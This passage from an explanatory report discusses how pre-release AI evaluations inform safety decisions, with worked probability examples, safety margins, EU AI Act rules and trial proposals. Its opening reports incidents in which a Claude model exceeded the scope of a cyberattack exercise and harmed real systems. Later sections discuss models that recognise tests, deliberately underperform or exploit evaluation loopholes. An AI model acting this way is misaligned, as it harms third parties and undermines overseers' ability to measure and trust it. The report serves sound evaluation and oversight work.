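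The experiments support this conclusion fairly well for Mythos 5, because researchers changed the evidence and observed what the model did. The incidents don't show that the models had secret goals. In every run, the model stayed focused on the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened.

They do show that the tests before release missed something. The Anthropic system card for Mythos 5, which reports on the model's testing, rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better than most earlier Claude models', but noted that it was sometimes reckless. Anthropic says that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted area. So the tests may have failed because they didn't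 cover this kind of situation, whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested.

A failure rate calculated from the incidents depends almost entirely on the denominator. The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, giving a rate of about 0.004%. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. A separate incident at the AI Security Institute gives a rate between these two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the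 internet, as was then its normal practice.

All three figures could be right for their own conditions, but none measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but the incidents provide no evidence for it because they all happened during attack exercises.

Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's simulation. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might therefore not take such actions if they were connected to real systems. They might also have behaved well in the other runs partly because they suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and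 the AI Security Institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated the institute's incident, advise evaluators to count harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real. Mythos 5's reasoning included the same claim while it was attacking real systems, so the claim alone doesn't show that a model would stop if the targets were real. Still, attacking a fictional company in a simulation harms nobody and may be what the exercise requires. An evaluator can test whether the model would stop by running the same scenario with increasingly clear evidence that the targets are real, in an environment with no outside connection, and reporting how strong the evidence has to be before the model stops.

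## Using the results in safety decisions

A developer who has test results for a new model can release it as planned, restrict it (for instance by adding filters or admitting only verified users), or hold it back and investigate further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies that connect these choices to tests. The policies mostly use if-then rules: if a model comes close to a stated level of capability, the company adds safeguards or delays.

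The EU has a similar scheme in a voluntary code, which AI companies can follow to show they meet their legal duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company chooses how much risk it accepts but has to define the levels in advance. This keeps the company from accepting more risk as a release date approaches.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

For example, a developer might give her new model a written test of facts that an amateur would need to make a weapon. Before the test, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it would give an amateur serious help. She expects 95% of dangerous models to score high, but also 60% of harmless ones, since many of them know the facts too. Among 1,000 models like hers, the results would be as follows:

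| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Low score | 5 | 360 | 1.4% |
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A high score raises the probability of danger only from 10% to about 15%, while a low score cuts it to about 1.4%. The test is better at ruling out danger than at confirming it because a model needs the facts to give serious help, but having them isn't enough.

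In a direct test, by contrast, a success is often much stronger evidence than a failure, as it was with the simulated company network. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That is right if "safe" means certainly safe, but a low score on a good proxy can still indicate that danger is much less likely.

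Whether 1.4% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is *k* times as bad as withholding a harmless one. Releasing all 365 low scorers would release 5 dangerous models, which is as bad as withholding 5*k* harmless ones. Withholding them all would withhold 360 harmless models, so release is better when *k* is below 72. Without the test, the developer would withhold every model if *k* were above 9 (900/100). Between 9 and 72, the test is useful only because it lets her release the low scorers, since she would have withheld the high scorers anyway.

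For a danger such as an engineered pandemic, *k* is almost certainly far above 72, so this test could be only part of the case for release. A low score on a second test with the same error rates would reduce the probability to about 0.17%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Two written tests of similar knowledge probably give wrong results for some of the same models.

### When every new model scores high

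The test loses its value once nearly all models score high on it. If all dangerous models and 98% of harmless ones score high, a high score raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 10.2%. A low score would still be very reassuring, but fewer than 2% of models would get one.

This has largely happened with biology tests. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

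The scores are also too close together to distinguish between models. James Zhang reports that before its release in August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. The best models in that comparison were within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

Developers have mostly responded with precautions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. This is sensible while the safeguards are inexpensive, although filters can also block legitimate scientists. A very expensive precaution is harder to justify this way. Anthropic acknowledges that its own uncertainty is a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry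 to act.

A harder test can restore the value for a while. GPT-6 Astra still does poorly on the test of complete cloning plans, for example. But a low score on a harder test is reassuring only if the danger requires the extra skill it measures. If an attacker could succeed with a simpler method, the harder test would be no more informative than the easier one.

### When a low score is unsafe to rely on

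Under-elicitation means failing to bring out what a model can do, for example because of weak prompts or missing tools. In the example above, if under-elicitation turns 30% of the high scores into low ones, the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous rises from 1.4% to 6%. If it affects only dangerous models, perhaps because they recognise the test and deliberately underperform, the chance is 8.5%, and the developer learns almost nothing from a low score.

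The number of attempts can matter as much as the prompt. A model that completes a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). The 67% figure is the relevant one if an attacker can tell which attempt worked.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls on developers to minimise both under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. Testers have to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and give the model the tools it will have in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the measures eight developers reported against these requirements. The reported measures include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts at some tasks in tests on weapons.

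A developer with a detailed policy can still leave simple steps out of its tests. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under such a policy and found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason in steps. It thought the risk that the tests had substantially understated the model's abilities was low, and it began tracking such gaps systematically.

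Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A model that exploits a loophole in a coding test may look more capable than it is, while one that recognises a safety test may look less capable or better behaved. Developers therefore can't correct for both problems by adjusting every score by the same amount.

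### Thresholds and safety margins

Developers try to allow for such errors by acting before a score reaches the level they consider dangerous. Under the EU code, they must account for three uncertainties when setting this safety margin: the model may improve after the test, the assessment may be wrong, and people may get around the safeguards. The code specifically mentions under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

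A worked example with invented numbers shows how a developer could set a margin. Her test has 200 planning tasks, and she has evidence that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete about 70% of them. She subtracts 10 points because attackers may find better prompts and tools, 8 points for updates to the model over the next six months, and 6 points for chance in which tasks are on the test. She then acts on any score of 46% or more:

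- Below 46%, she releases the model with ordinary safeguards.
- From 46% to 69%, she holds the model back or restricts it while she investigates.
- From 70%, she withholds the model until she can show that stronger safeguards work.

The 6 points are easy to defend because they are 1.645 standard errors for a score near 50%. The other two allowances need evidence. Records of how much scores rose when a second team tried to improve them would help justify the first, and records of past updates would help justify the second. The margin also doesn't cover mistakes about which score indicates danger. If models become dangerous at 40% rather than 70%, the developer will release dangerous models even though she calculated the margin correctly.

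Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to set a buffer in advance. An early version of its policy required a buffer to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. The October 2024 review found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that current techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. Anthropic relied on past observations and rough predictions instead.

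Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer commits to particular tests. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry ask each developer for a strong argument that the risk is low. This approach accurately reflects the state of the science and avoids treating a poor test as decisive. But it weakens the protection that CSET sees in fixed levels, because a company under pressure to release a model can persuade itself that its argument is strong. Anthropic recognises that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ideally judge the arguments.

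One threshold in the policy is defined partly by an outcome rather than a test score. Anthropic would treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if AI progress reached twice its previous rate and automation had plausibly caused much of the increase. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Observing the outcome directly avoids the need for a proxy, but a developer who waits to observe it loses the time that a margin is meant to provide. The policy therefore also counts an expected doubling, which requires a forecast.

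### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists two conditions, either of which puts a model in the Act's systemic-risk class. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The second is that the European Commission decides the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

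The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This is the only number in the article, which doesn't name a benchmark or set a pass mark. The Commission can add benchmarks and change the thresholds as technology develops.

For the second route, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. One covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use. The others include the model's size, training data and number of users. The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so a benchmark score can support a classification but doesn't determine it.

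The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A benchmark used for the first route therefore has to measure how close a model is to the frontier, which is easier than showing that the model is dangerous. But the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of systemic risk as well as capability. There is little evidence that benchmarks can predict systemic risk, because hardly any records pair models' scores with large-scale harm.

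Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose measuring how close a model is to the frontier by combining its scores on several benchmarks, such as GPQA and the coding test HumanEval, into one number and comparing it with that of a reference model chosen by the authorities. They would update the method every six months, because a test that all leading models pass can't show which of them is ahead. They also want measures to stop companies from deliberately lowering their models' scores, since a low score would spare a developer legal duties.

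Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability doesn't always mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. He wants regulators to use safety benchmarks alongside capability benchmarks. To save money, he would reserve the most rigorous safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. This is reasonable, but it could miss a less capable general model with a specific dangerous tendency, which is the case he is worried about.

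Regulators would also have to choose the safety benchmarks carefully. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability, and these would add little to a capability threshold. When tests of the same safety concept disagree, the classification could depend on which test is chosen. Both proposals are expert advice to the Commission, not Commission policy.

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to try to provoke harmful behaviour. The EU code allows a lighter process for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the older model's, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect more risk. This comparison can rule out added risk only if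 the benchmarks can still detect an improvement. If both models score 98% on an easy test, the newer one could still be much more capable.

### Trials twice a year

Better evidence about real effects takes time to gather. In his February 2026 post for METR, Righetti notes that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial of novices that he helped run. He therefore proposes running benchmarks on every model and trials perhaps twice a year, to check whether developers are still interpreting the benchmark results correctly.

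Righetti argues that cost isn't the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could share. Developers can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but it loses much of its value if models outscore experts within months. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

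A useful trial could cost more, though. The first one was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, and doing so would take nearly six times as many participants. Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. But if everyone in the AI group can use all the models, the trial measures their combined effect and can't show whether the model with the highest benchmark score helps most. Testing each model with a separate group would show this but require more participants. Two trials a year could soon show that a benchmark is badly misleading, but collecting enough results to forecast uplift from its scores would take years.

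Righetti's proposal applies only where a release is reasonably reversible. If a trial finds a problem with a closed model, its developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months at a higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says the argument fails if the developer can't undo the release, if the possible harm before the next trial is intolerable, or if the wait is too long. A developer can't undo the public release of a model's weights. As James Zhang explains, people can then copy and modify the model, and its developer can't monitor them or withdraw it.

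The wait for results could be long even with two trials a year. The first trial began in June 2025, and Righetti published his post about the results eight months later. If later trials took as long, a developer that released a model just after one began would wait six months for the next trial and another eight for its results, or 14 months in all. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so by then an open model might offer the same help, and the developer could no longer make that help unavailable by restricting its own model. Faster analysis would make the proposal much stronger, as would the continuous trial that Righetti suggests for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since good filters can take months to develop.

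### A reporting template

A safety decision is easier to check if the developer records what it depends on. Under the EU code, developers must justify accepting the risk and list foreseeable conditions that would undermine the justification. They must generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. The template below covers a single test result, with the invented 200-task test for a closed model as the example.

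| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, the model will not raise the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks by more than 10 percentage points over internet search |
| Design | Proxy task: 200 written planning tasks, with action at 46% |
| Linking evidence | In trials of two earlier models, the one that scored 35% stayed within the 10-point limit and the one that scored 72% exceeded it |
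| Conditions | Safeguards off; web search and biology software available; best of five attempts; experts checked a sample of the grades |
| Uncertainty | Score of 38%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 45%; only two models support the link; the model may have recognised the test |
| Expiry date | Six months after the test, or earlier if the model gets new tools or a major update |
| Result that would change the decision | A score of 46% or more, or a trial that finds uplift above 10 points; the company would then limit biology help to verified users |

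The report expires after six months because the safety margin allowed 8 points for updates over that period. If an update after two months raises the score by 9 points, to 47%, the developer has to act then, even though the report would not expire for another four months.
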